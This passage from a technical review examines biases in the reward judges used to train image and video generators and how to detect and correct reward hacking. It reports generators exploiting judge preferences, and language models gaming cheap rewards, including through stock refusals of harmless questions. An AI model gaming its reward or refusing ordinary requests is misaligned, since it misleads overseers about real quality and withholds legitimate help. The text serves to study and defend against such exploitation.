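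Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift in *Bias at the End of the Score*. Their prompts described occupations, such as a doctor working in a hospital, without mentioning race or gender. They first searched for starting noise that would make the generator show, say, a Black woman for that prompt, and then ran 100 steps of optimisation against a judge. With ImageReward or HPS as the judge, more than 80% of the images of Black people were labelled White afterwards. Of all images that started as non-White, 76% were labelled White after optimisation against ImageReward, 89% against HPS and 36% against CLIP. Optimisation against ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, the opposite of HPSv2.1's effect on faces.

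Part of this could happen with any reward. The search had to push the generator towards people it seldom shows for these prompts, and further changes to the noise might let it return to its usual output. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the optimisation in reverse, towards lower scores, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. The difference between judges is less informative, because the method gives each judge its own weight and so may change the images by different amounts. The labels are also a problem, because they come from comparing an image's CLIP embedding with the average embedding of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so optimising against it could change the labels more than what a viewer sees.

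These percentages can't be used to predict the effects of training. Noise optimisation finds changes that raise one image's score, and may reach noise that random sampling would almost never produce. Training has to find a single set of weights that raises the score over many prompts, and GRPO can't reinforce a change until some video in a group shows it. However, a small shift from training persists for every user, while noise optimisation affects only one image.

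Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether the scores favour some groups by scoring sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, then regressing the score on both. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for a prompt about a "dishonest" person. Earrings, facial hair or the background sometimes differed within a set too. Cai and colleagues found a different pattern for HPS in their FLUX test, where HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both scored White people slightly below an equal share. The two studies used different images and prompts, and one reports ranks, which can be consistent even when the differences are very small, while the other reports sizes. For now, the sign of HPS's racial preference seems to depend on the test images, which is a reason to make them with the generator that will be trained.

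The judges tended to score images higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job in the United States, though they still scored men higher for quite a few majority-female jobs. A generator that drifted toward the main pattern would show more female nurses and more male mechanics, while the overall share of women might hardly move. A developer therefore has to count men and women for each prompt as well as in total. The pattern was weaker in images with uniforms and workplaces than in plain portraits, so it may be weaker still in a video with a full scene around the person.

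Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested whether optimisation makes images more sexual. They prompted the model for full-body photographs of a man or a woman doing ordinary things, such as holding a book or riding a bike. An automatic classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. With PickScore as the judge, the share of images above the lowest level rose on average by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin as a share of the visible person also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

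Changing an image's noise for 100 steps might have this effect whatever the reward, so the study included a control that uses no human choices and depends only on the amount of fine detail in the image. This control is hard to interpret because the main text describes it as adding fine detail and the appendix describes it as removing it. PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward tested. The classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's in similar clothing, but the skin measure, which comes from a different model, shows the same pattern.

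The human choices behind PickScore are a plausible source. The Pick-a-Pic dataset came from anonymous users who typed their own prompts and picked the image they liked, and an earlier audit found illegal sexual material in it. In the video results, the share of men fell from 90% to 69% under PickScore. This is closer to gender balance but may not be progress overall, because Cai and colleagues didn't measure how the additional women were dressed or posed.

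### Unrequested people and anime

The unrequested people in the report by Liu and colleagues appeared while the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was being trained against DiNa-LRM, their own latent judge. The training used a fast variant of GRPO with 32 prompts per update and 18 images per prompt. The examples come from update 780, by which point the judge had scored about 450,000 images. The generator had also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic or photographic picture. Both changes affect details the prompt leaves open, as one would expect if the judge had a stable content preference.

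The training method may have encouraged changes of this kind. The fast variant trains only the first three denoising steps, which set the global structure of an image. Training can therefore raise the reward mainly by changing what the image shows and how it is laid out, for example by adding a person.

Liu and colleagues call both changes reward hacking. PickScore, which they tracked as a held-out judge, gives that some support, because it rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or declined late in the run. But they show only a few examples of each change and no counts, so the size of the drift is unknown. They noticed that images with people scored higher, which fits the drift, but they report no test on matched pairs, and those images may also have been better made. They also noticed that the judge tended to score attractive images with small departures from the prompt above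 plainer ones that followed it exactly.

DiNa-LRM isn't a VLM, so these observations aren't direct evidence about VLM judges. But it learned from about 800,000 comparisons in HPDv3, the dataset behind the VLM judge HPSv3. If raters in that dataset chose pictures with people or illustrated pictures more often, HPSv3 may have picked up the same preference. Liu and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv3, but only for 150 updates and with a different method, and they report the run's scores without describing its images. Having both judges score matched pairs of images, with and without people and in photographic and illustrated versions, would show whether they share the preference.

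## Telling real quality gains from exploitation of the judge

When a training run raises the judge's score, six kinds of evidence can help the developer tell whether the videos got better. From weakest to strongest, they are a higher score from the training judge, a higher score from a held-out judge, benchmark results on things the judge didn't reward, a blind comparison by people, the same comparison with content held fixed, and a second training run with the content preference removed from the judge.

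### The training score and its parts

A higher training score on new prompts shows that the optimisation worked and that the gain isn't limited to the training prompts. But content drift or artefacts can also raise the score, so the increase doesn't establish that the videos are better. If the developer also counts what appears in the videos, they can use the same scores to measure how much of the gain came with a change in content.

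Take a run with these results:

| | Share before | Mean score before | Share after | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos with people | 30% | 6.4 | 70% | 6.5 |
| Videos without people | 70% | 5.8 | 30% | 5.9 |

The overall average rises from 5.98 to 6.32, a gain of 0.34. Each group gained 0.10, so the average would have risen by 0.10 if the shares had stayed the same. The other 0.24 comes from the changed mix, because the share of the group that scores 0.6 higher grew by 40 percentage points, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

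When the groups improve by different amounts, the gain at fixed content depends on whether the old or new shares weight the groups. If videos with people had gained 0.20 and the others nothing, the gain at fixed content would be 0.06 with the old share of videos with people (30%) and 0.14 with the new one (70%). Averaging the old and new shares gives 0.10, and the rest of the gain counts as the effect of the changed mix. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) used a similar method for language models, grouping answers by length and weighting each group by its share of the pooled answers from before and after training. On one dataset, WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers, and only 2% came from higher scores at a given length.

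The 0.10 may still come from exploitation. "With people" is a coarse category, and within it the faces may have become more attractive, the camera closer or the movement slower. The developer can split the groups further, for example by amount of motion, to see whether the 0.10 shrinks. The 0.10 would also include the effect of any artefacts that the judge mistakes for detail, because these can raise a video's score regardless of its content.

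The developer may want the change behind the 0.24, since the starting share of 30% was never a target and viewers may like seeing more people. The 0.6 gap between the groups also doesn't isolate the judge's content preference, because the videos aren't matched pairs and those with people may be better made. If matched pairs show a preference of 0.4, it accounts for 0.16 of the 0.24, and the other 0.08 comes from a shift towards videos that scored higher for other reasons.

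Doing the calculation for each prompt and then averaging is safer. Suppose training adds people mainly to lake scenes, which score low with or without people. The average for videos with people then falls, even though no scene got worse. The developer also needs many videos. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, then 500 videos from before training and 500 from after give the 0.10 a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.24. With 2,000 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.03 to 0.17.

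### Held-out judges

If a generator exploits a flaw peculiar to the training judge, such as a tendency to score a certain texture as fine detail, its videos probably won't score higher with an unrelated judge that wasn't used in training. A higher score from the second judge is therefore decent evidence against this kind of exploitation. It is much weaker evidence that the generator isn't exploiting a preference that both judges may share.

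Judges can share a preference for three reasons. They may be built on the same base model, as PickScore and HPSv2 both were on CLIP. They may have been trained on the same human choices, as HPSv3 and the latent judge DiNa-LRM were. Or the raters behind two unrelated datasets may have had similar tastes. PickScore and HPSv3 both tend to score attractive faces higher, for example, so we can't use PickScore to tell whether a generator trained against HPSv3 is exploiting that preference.

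Judges that receive the same kind of input can also miss the same flaws. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes the "Janus problem" in 3D generation, where an object has several front faces because the judge scores one flat view at a time. A second judge that works the same way would miss the extra faces too. Checking one frame-by-frame video judge with another has the same problem.

Researchers usually check a held-out judge for the point where its score stops following the training score. Liu, Yang and colleagues saw no obvious sign of hacking in a run of 150 updates, in which PickScore and the training score rose together. In their longer run, the one that produced unrequested people and anime, the two scores diverged only late in training, so agreement early on doesn't rule out hacking later.

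*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues for relying on the shape of the curves. It studies language models whose answers a judge checks against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the answers. Because the stronger judge also makes mistakes, the study considers only whether the two judges' curves diverge, not the size of the gap between them. It argues that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant and so can neither create nor hide a divergence.

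A bias that adds the same amount to every output doesn't affect how much a judge's average score changes during training. A content preference does, because it adds only to the outputs with that content, and their share changes during training. For example, if a held-out judge scores videos with people 0.2 higher and their share goes from 10% to 86%, its average rises by 0.15 even if quality stays the same. If the judge instead scored those videos 0.2 lower, the same shift would reduce its average by 0.15, which could make a real improvement look like hacking.

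A panel of judges helps if their errors differ. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also about text, counts a criterion as met only when GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree. If each judge wrongly accepted 20% of unmet criteria and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly accept only 0.8%, but if they made the same errors, the panel would be no better than one judge. The study checked its panel against human graders in medicine and science, but still treats it as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

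A developer should therefore check the held-out judge's errors on matched pairs before relying on it. Suppose that on 200 pairs the training judge disagrees with the majority of raters 60 times and the held-out judge 50 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 15 pairs. If both are wrong on 40, the held-out judge shares most of its errors on this attribute with the training judge, and a high score from it adds little evidence that a quality gain is real.

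The same pairs make the held-out score easier to interpret. If the held-out judge scores videos with people 0.3 higher than those without, and the share of videos with people has risen by 40 percentage points, the changed mix alone should raise the average score by 0.12, so only a rise beyond that suggests better videos.

### Comparing individual outputs

Two averages can also hide what happened to individual outputs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared answers one by one. They studied models that answer questions about images, not models that generate them, so their percentages don't carry over to video, but their measures do. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters against cheap automatic rewards. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then evaluated the answers from before and after reinforcement learning (RL).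 The measures are:

- **Reward–oracle gap:** the average change in the evaluator's score, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- **Worse rate:** the share of questions on which the later answer scores lower than the earlier one.
- **Reward hacking rate:** the share of later answers that the evaluator classifies as hacking, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question.
- **Newly rewarded failure rate:** the same share, counted only where the training reward scored the later answer above the earlier one.

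One of the rewards depended mainly on whether the model refused or answered. Under this reward, the smallest model's training score rose, but its average score from the evaluator fell by 0.98 points, and the evaluator classified 42.6% of its answers as hacking. If the evaluator is even roughly accurate, the answers got worse.

A better reward also compared each answer with a reference answer. With this reward, the largest model's average score rose by 0.22, but 26.4% of its answers scored lower than before. Yao and colleagues conclude that an average gain can hide individual losses. This is true, but even an unchanged model would, by chance, score lower on its second answer up to half the time. The share of lower-scoring answers therefore needs a control that compares two answers from the starting model to the same prompt. This is especially true for video, because new starting noise gives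 a different video every time.

The newly rewarded failure rate is the most useful of the four for diagnosis. If it exceeds the overall hacking rate, bad answers receive a disproportionate share of the reward gains. Some of these failures may be old ones that now score higher, because the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier answer also failed. A higher rate therefore doesn't prove that training creates new failures, although Yao and colleagues take it as proof. A video developer can avoid this problem by taking only prompts where people found the starting model's video acceptable and the judge scored the new video higher, then measuring how often people reject the new video.

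Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may reflect the evaluator's biases. The evaluator belongs to the same family as the models it evaluated, so those models may share some of its biases. People could serve as the evaluator for a few hundred pairs of videos.

### Dimensions the judge did not reward

If training improves image quality at the expense of motion, a benchmark that measures motion separately will show the loss. The developer has to read each dimension's score separately, because the overall score can be high even when motion has collapsed, as in the run where VBench's overall score reached 80 while hardly any clip moved. An improvement on an unrewarded dimension isn't always independent evidence of better quality, since some dimensions, such as subject consistency, tend to rise when the subject stops moving.

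A general benchmark may also miss the damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in judges of text to compare the biased reward with a clean one. Language models exploited biases towards certain wording and towards self-praise on both datasets, but they didn't exploit a bias about tone on one dataset or about format on the other. Where hacking occurred, the models got worse at the kind of task they had trained on, but some hardly declined on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. The evaluation prompts for a video generator should therefore include the kind used in training.

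Drift in content is harder to catch this way, because most benchmarks check whether a video matches a description. Wei, Zhang and colleagues' *UniVBench* (2026) covers more than most, with eight dimensions that include lighting and camera work, which they say VBench leaves out. Its captions describe the source video on all eight. A caption that thorough specifies whether a market is crowded, so a generator that fills every unspecified market with shoppers could still score well. Detailed captions test whether the generator can follow instructions, so finding out what it adds by default requires short prompts that leave such details open.

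### Blind comparison by people

In a blind comparison, human raters see two videos for the same prompt, one from the starting model and one from the trained generator, placed on random sides. If they choose the trained generator's video more often, training did more than fool a neural network. But they may prefer the change in content rather than better workmanship.

Human votes are expensive, so some developers have a VLM do the judging and use human votes to correct it. *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps 500 sets of images and 300 sets of videos, each with outputs from four models and a human ranking. When a new model arrives, a VLM ranks its output together with the four old ones. The VLM's ranking of the new output gets more weight when its order for the old outputs is closer to the human order.

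This works if the VLM's mistakes are noise, and the derivation explicitly assumes they are unrelated to the ability of the model being judged. A content preference can violate that assumption. The VLM may rank four older models exactly as human raters do and still place the new one too high because its videos show more people. Li, Li and colleagues also discard human rankings that differ too much from their overall leaderboard, which removes careless votes but probably also some that reflect uncommon tastes.

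### A claim of no reward hacking

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports no evidence of reward hacking after training against VLM judges. The generator is a language model that writes Python code to animate a physical scene, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. Each scene comes with 4 to 12 statements that should be true of the animation. Three VLMs (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V) vote on whether the statements hold, and the reward is 1 only if every statement does. The generator was trained with GRPO for 150 steps, without a KL penalty.

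A fourth VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did the testing. It had no part in the training, though it comes from the same family as one of the training judges. People also checked the 7-billion-parameter model at three stages:

| Stage | Playable videos | Passed by test VLM | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| After supervised tuning | 30.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
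| After RL | 81.5% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

The steady agreement between the test VLM and people can't confirm a genuine improvement on its own, although Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that it does. Agreement drops by the same amount whether the VLM passes an animation that people fail or fails one that people pass. If the VLM had passed all of the disputed animations after RL and people had failed them, agreement would still be 88.7%, even though every disagreement would have inflated the model's score. The base model's 100% agreement means little, because neither the VLM nor the people passed any of its animations.

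The agreement figures also can't cover the same responses as the pass rates. After supervised tuning, the VLM passes 4.4% of responses and people pass 6.1%, so they can disagree on at most 10.5%, but the reported disagreement is 11.8%. Perhaps the agreement figures cover only playable videos. The study's separate check of animations from another model, DeepSeek-R1, included only videos that had rendered.

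If so, we can separate the VLM's wrong approvals from its wrong rejections. After supervised tuning, people passed 20.3% of playable videos and the VLM passed 14.7%. After RL, people passed 19.4% and the VLM passed 13.6%. Together with the disagreement rates, these figures imply that the VLM wrongly passed about 3.1% of playable videos before RL and 2.8% after. The lack of growth in wrong approvals is better evidence against hacking than the agreement rate, but it depends on a guess about what that rate covers. *Rubric Dropout* directly tracks a similar quantity, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.

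Wang, Wang and colleagues publish all four counts for DeepSeek-R1. The VLM and people both passed 613 videos, both failed 1,263, the VLM alone passed 108, and people alone passed 152. The same four counts for each stage of training would have shown whether the quality gains were real or came from exploiting the judge.

The strongest support for their claim is the human pass rate, which rose from 6.1% to 15.8% during RL. But people passed about a fifth of the playable videos both before and after, so the 7B model's gain came from writing code that produced a playable video far more often. The extra videos may come from harder scenes, which could hide some improvement in the physics. Producing more playable videos is a real gain, but checking whether a video plays doesn't take a VLM, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the VLMs' visual judgement can be exploited.

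The 32-billion-parameter model is a better test of that. In cases where the base, tuned and RL versions all produced a playable video, the test VLM's pass rate rose from 24% to 44% during RL. This gain depends most on the VLM's judgment of what the videos show, but it has the weakest human evidence. People checked the 32B model only after RL, and the study reports how often they agreed with the VLM (86.9%) but not their own pass rate.

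In the DeepSeek-R1 check, 19% of the disagreements involved important motion outside the frame that the VLM treated as visible. A model could exploit this error by placing difficult motion off screen. Counting such animations before and after RL would show whether it did.

Even a well-supported finding of no hacking here wouldn't apply to a photorealistic generator. The scene descriptions are very detailed and the animations consist of simple shapes, so the judge's preference for people, faces or polish has little opportunity to affect its scores.

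### Human comparison with content held fixed

The developer can restrict the blind comparison to pairs in which both videos show people or neither does. If raters still choose the trained generator's videos, the presence of people isn't the only reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues made a similar matched comparison of playable animations, with a VLM in place of human raters.

After strong drift there may be hardly any empty markets left to compare, and those few may be unusual. Adding "with shoppers" or "nobody about" to the prompt for both generators gives enough pairs of each kind. But this tests prompts more explicit than the ones users write, and the trained generator may behave differently when the prompt specifies whether shoppers are present.

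Videos matched on one attribute can still differ on others. Two videos of a market may both show shoppers, but the trained generator's shoppers may be younger, closer to the camera or in warmer light. Matching on all of these quickly reduces the number of usable pairs, so it makes sense to match first on whatever the judge preferred most in the tests before training.

### Retraining without the preference

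The most direct way to test how a judge's preference affected the generator is to train again without that preference. The developer uses the same starting model, prompts and settings, but corrects the judge for the preference. People then compare both trained generators with the starting model.

Answer length in language models is one example. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the reward to discourage padding kept the length at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the gain, and probably all of it, therefore didn't require longer answers. But another language model scores the benchmark, so the gain could still reflect other preferences that it shares with the training judge.

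If the second run brings the share of market videos that show people back to about 30%, and human raters still find the videos better made, then the preference caused the drift and the quality gain didn't depend on it. If the share still rises to 70%, something else caused the drift, perhaps another preference or the fact that the best videos happened to contain people. A smaller quality gain is harder to interpret, because the correction may have made the judge worse at recognising quality.

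Correcting the judge also changes the spread of its scores, which changes the strength of the training, so the second generator may differ only because it moved less far from the starting model. Comparing checkpoints at a similar KL divergence reduces this problem. Each version also needs more than one run, since two runs with identical settings can differ. Retraining therefore takes the most compute of the six kinds of evidence, and it covers only the preferences that someone thought to remove.

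### When raters share the judge's preference

One objection to all the human evidence is that the judge learned its preferences from people. If raters like markets with shoppers, they will approve of a generator that adds shoppers, so their approval doesn't show that the videos are better made. Adding more raters would only measure the same taste more precisely.

One option is to ask raters separately about workmanship, prompt fit and enjoyment, as in the test on matched pairs. A generator that gains only on enjoyment is giving people what they like without making better videos. However, the study of attractive faces found that raters don't separate these questions very well, even when the instructions ask about image quality. Prompt fit is also a weak test for details the prompt doesn't mention, since adding a shopper doesn't contradict "a street market at dawn". It may work better to ask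 raters to list everything in the video that the prompt didn't mention, and compare the lists before and after training.

Holding content fixed is a stronger reply, because raters can't favour the video with people if both have them. But this only tests how well the videos are made, not whether it is better for 70% of them to show people than 30%. Raters may also share the judge's taste in unmatched features, such as skin or light.

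The developer can also ask the people who write the prompts, before they see any video, whether they want people in it, don't want them, or don't mind. Suppose that of 200 users, 50 want people, 30 don't, and 120 don't mind. Any overall share between 25% and 85% could in principle satisfy everyone. The survey would be evidence against a generator that shows people 98% of the time, but it wouldn't show whether 30% or 70% is better. Users may also not know what they want until they see it, and someone who had pictured an empty market may be delighted with a full one. That is a fair reason to change the product, provided the developer describes the gain as a change in content.

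Pairwise votes can also reward a loss of variety, even when nobody's taste is wrong. If 60% of viewers would choose a market video with people in it, a generator that always includes people wins 60% of votes against one that never does. Always including people therefore wins the most votes, but the other 40% of viewers never get the video they would have picked. Comparing single videos can't detect this loss. Raters would have to compare sets of several videos per prompt from each generator.

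None of this measures quality entirely independently of taste. Shared taste is less of a problem for sharpness, anatomy and flicker, because raters can point to a fault and others can check it. The distinction between quality and preference may not be worth keeping for composition and mood.

### What to report

A reader who wants to judge a claimed improvement needs at least the following:

1. The training judge's average score before and after, on prompts outside the training set, and the rule used to choose the checkpoint.
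2. The share of videos with each attribute that the prompts leave open, before and after, and the split of the score gain into fixed content and changed mix.
3. The held-out judge's score, its base model and training data, and its own preferences on matched pairs.
4. Every benchmark dimension separately, including motion.
5. Human pass rates or win rates, with a control that compares the starting model with itself.
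6. The four counts of judge and human verdicts at each stage (both pass, both fail, judge only, people only), using the training judge.
7. A human comparison with content held fixed, for any attribute whose share changed noticeably.

Retraining is too expensive to require every time, but a claim that a preference did or didn't cause the drift needs it. The results can then be read roughly as follows:

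| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Training score up; held-out score and human ratings flat or down | The generator is exploiting flaws peculiar to the training judge |
| Both judges up; human ratings flat; content changed | The judges share a content preference that the raters don't |
| People prefer the new videos overall, but not with content held fixed | Raters like the new content; the workmanship hasn't measurably improved |
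| People prefer the new videos with content held fixed; content changed | A real gain and drift together, unless raters favour something left unmatched |
| People prefer the new videos with content held fixed; content unchanged | A real gain, as far as the listed attributes can show |
| Judge-only passes become more common during training | The judge is increasingly fooled, even if overall agreement is steady |
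| After retraining without the preference, the quality gain remains and the drift disappears | The preference caused the drift and wasn't needed for the gain |

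## Correcting the judge

On new matched pairs, a repaired judge's difference in score should be close to zero, and on ordinary videos, its rankings should agree with human ratings at least as well as they did before the repair. The developer then has to train a generator against the judge, because a correction that works on the starting model's videos can fail once training changes the videos the model produces. Most published repairs have evidence from only some of these tests.

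### Better labels

If a preference comes from the raters, the developer can collect new choices that reflect it less. The easiest way is to change the instructions. Users who contributed to Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, were told to click the image they personally preferred, and the HPS datasets mixed personal taste with prompt fit and image quality. Mannering and colleagues found that attractive faces influenced rankings less when raters were asked about fidelity and quality instead of aesthetic preference.

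The fidelity wording helped only a little when the faces differed a lot in attractiveness. In the simulated leaderboard, attractive generated faces led much plainer real ones by 131 Elo points with the aesthetic wording and 117 with the fidelity wording, which means they won about 68% and 66% of comparisons. Wording mattered more when the faces were closer. Real faces that were about 10 points more attractive, on a scale of 100, led by 24 Elo points with the aesthetic wording and trailed by 3 with the fidelity wording. Slower rating may also help. ImageReward's raters wrote descriptions and gave numerical scores before ranking, and people who took longer over the faces survey tended to show less bias, though not to a statistically significant degree. New instructions don't correct existing labels, and replacing those is expensive.

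The developer can also show raters pairs in which the attribute can't decide the choice. DenseDPO, the method by Wu and colleagues, does this for motion. It takes a real video $x$ and mixes it with two different blocks of noise, $\epsilon^0$ and $\epsilon^1$:

$$x^i_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^i$$

The generator denoises both mixtures from that point instead of starting from pure noise. The early denoising steps normally determine the large movements, but the mixtures already contain those movements, so the two results move alike and differ in local detail. At η = 0.75, the results still keep the real video's motion and general content. The method needs real videos, but each pair takes fewer denoising steps.

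Training on these pairs preserved the generator's motion but gave worse visual quality and text fit than ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in such similar pairs. DenseDPO compensates by labeling each short segment, such as one second, which is possible because both clips show the same action at the same moment. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. A single label for the whole clip would have reinforced the winner's bad segments along with its good ones.

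DenseDPO used segment labels and a third as much labelled data as ordinary DPO, yet matched it on text alignment, visual quality and consistency, and produced much more motion. Existing VLMs were unreliable on whole five-second clips, but they labelled segments well enough that training on GPT's labels worked nearly as well as training on human labels.

Wu and colleagues train the generator directly on these pairs, without a judge. A developer could train a judge on them too, but if both clips in every pair move alike, the loss contains no information about motion. The judge then wouldn't learn a preference for stillness from the raters, but it would keep any preference about motion that its base network already had.

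Rebalancing the choices changes the judge's preference directly. Cai and colleagues deliberately trained judges to prefer men or women, and those preferences carried through to the generator. However, pushing a judge toward one preference is easier than leaving it with none.

Suppose raters choose the man in 60% of pairs that show one man and one woman. A judge that fits those choices learns a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of men. Multiplying the weight of the pairs where raters chose the man by two-thirds gives both outcomes the same total weight and removes the gap. This requires a gender label for every image. It also removes any preference for men that arose because their images were better drawn, so it works best after matching the pairs on quality.

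### Adjusting the score

Subtracting the part of the score that the attribute predicts needs no new labels and no retraining of the judge. Mannering and colleagues do this for attractiveness. Let $S$ be the judge's score for an image and $A$ the attractiveness that a classifier predicts for the face. The adjusted score is

$$\hat S = S - kA + c$$

with only two numbers, $k$ and $c$, to fit. They minimise

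$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term penalizes the squared change in score, which preserves the judge's other information. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when neither gives any information about the other. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Mannering and colleagues set λ to eight times the variance of the scores.

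They fitted the two numbers on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four judges and five image generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. The loss should leave a small correlation. If scores and attractiveness were normally distributed, minimizing the loss at this λ would leave a correlation of about 0.06 for HPSv3.

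Mannering and colleagues checked only the correlation. They didn't test whether the adjusted score still agrees with human choices or train a generator against it. Training could undo the correction, because the generator can now raise its reward by lowering $A$. The classifier makes mistakes, so the generator may learn to produce faces that the classifier rates as plain but people and the judge still rate as attractive. The size of the correction also depends on the generator. HPSv3's original correlation with attractiveness was 0.09 on FLUX.2 images and 0.35 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, so a developer would have to refit $k$ as training changes the faces.

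Mannering and colleagues want the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, but their formula subtracts the same amount whether or not it does, and none of their test prompts asks for it. With a prompt for "an attractive face", the adjustment could cancel part of the reward for following the prompt. A developer could switch off the adjustment for such prompts, but would need another model to identify them, and that model would sometimes make mistakes.

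The regression also can't separate the judge's preference from real quality. A badly distorted face looks less attractive, so the adjustment gives it back some of the score it deserved to lose. Matched pairs avoid this, as an example with people shows. Suppose videos with people score 0.6 higher on average, matched pairs put the preference at 0.4, and the other 0.2 reflects better quality. With a starting share of 30% and β = 0.1, the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty gives these results:

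| Amount subtracted for people | Share of videos with people after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| 0.4, the preference from matched pairs | 76% |
| 0.6, the whole difference in average score | 30% |

Subtracting 0.4 corrects the judge's error, but people still become much more common because videos with people are better made. Subtracting 0.6 keeps the share of videos with people at its starting value, but does so by penalising good videos for showing people. A developer has to decide whether to correct the judge's error or keep the share constant before choosing how much to subtract.

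### Retraining on counterexamples

A developer can train the judge to rank examples of its mistake correctly, rather than adjust its scores afterwards. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* uses this approach to correct how a judge scores still videos. It starts with a judge built on Qwen3-VL-32B and trained on about 7,700 edited videos with human quality ratings. The counterexamples come from the motion ladder, where each original edit should score above versions of itself that repeat frames (hold-2 and hold-4) or freeze completely.

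Training the judge on examples alone wasn't enough to correct it. Afterwards, it ranked the original above the frozen clip 73% of the time, up from 57%, but above the hold-2 clip only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier using the old judge's internal features recognised frozen clips with 96% accuracy but hold-2 clips with only 53%. Information about mild slowing was therefore hard to recover from those features, if it was there at all.

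The repaired judge receives motion as a separate input, the difference between neighbouring frames:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

The tanh function limits the effect of very large changes. The judge combines these differences with the ordinary video at an early layer.

With that input, there is an easy shortcut, which is to give a higher score to anything that moves. A generator could exploit this by shaking the picture. The study therefore adds fake-motion clips, made by shifting each frame at random by up to six pixels and rotating it by up to two degrees, and trains the judge to score the original above them. The remaining ingredient is an anchor. On ordinary edits, the new judge's scores have to correlate with those of a frozen copy of the old judge, because training on rankings of damaged clips alone would turn it into a motion detector that has lost much of its ability to judge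 quality. Removing one ingredient at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version of the judge | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats fake motion | Correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fake-motion clips | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

On the VE-Bench ladders, the composite of standard metrics gave a motion-suppressed clip the highest score in 97% of cases, and the repaired judge did so in none. The composite is a different judge, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair. The old version of the repaired judge made this error in 51% of cases, and the repair reduced that to 0%. Adding a separate score for motion that matches the source video, without retraining, reduced the error rate to 31%.

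The repair also works on clips unlike the training examples. The repaired judge scored the original above a smoothly slowed version 95% of the time and above a version with a frozen middle section 91% of the time. It did worse when the false motion was smooth. It agreed with the majority of human raters 77% of the time on clips whose movement came from another video, compared with 90% or more on hold-2 and hold-4.

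The study then trained two generators against the repaired judge. Motion changed by +1% on the UniVideo edits that started with real movement and by +9% on CogVideoX-2b, compared with −61% and +19% under the composite. This is the best evidence that any correction of a judge prevents drift in training, but the samples are tiny. UniVideo's measured fit to the text didn't improve, whereas it rose by 0.05 under the composite, so UniVideo may have kept its motion only because it hardly changed. The study doesn't report training against the old judge, so we don't know how much motion would have disappeared without the repair.

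The repaired judge compares the edit with a source video, so text-to-video training, which has no source video, would need some changes. Frozen and shaken copies of generated clips could still serve as counterexamples, except for prompts such as "a mountain lake", where a nearly still clip may be a good result.

### Changing the judge's form

A developer can also change what raters label, how the judge turns a VLM's features into a number, or how many judges take part.

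*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) replaced comparisons with pass/fail labels. A rater watches one video and decides whether it passes on a single criterion, such as obeying physical laws or showing people and objects without deformities. Five raters agreed with one another more often on these labels (77%) than on comparisons (55%), and the advantage remained after correcting for chance agreement. The approach still needs a lot of labelling; Lian and colleagues collected labels for 250,000 training videos.

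The judge trains on pairs of one passing and one failing video, which may come from different prompts. This makes full use of the labels but could create a new content preference. Suppose half of the videos show people, and 40% of those pass the deformity check, compared with 80% of videos without people. When only one video in a pair shows people, the video without them is the passing one six times out of seven. A judge that can't detect deformities well can fit these pairs by giving videos with people lower scores.

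Their loss partly counteracts this. It also pairs passing videos with each other and treats them as ties. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

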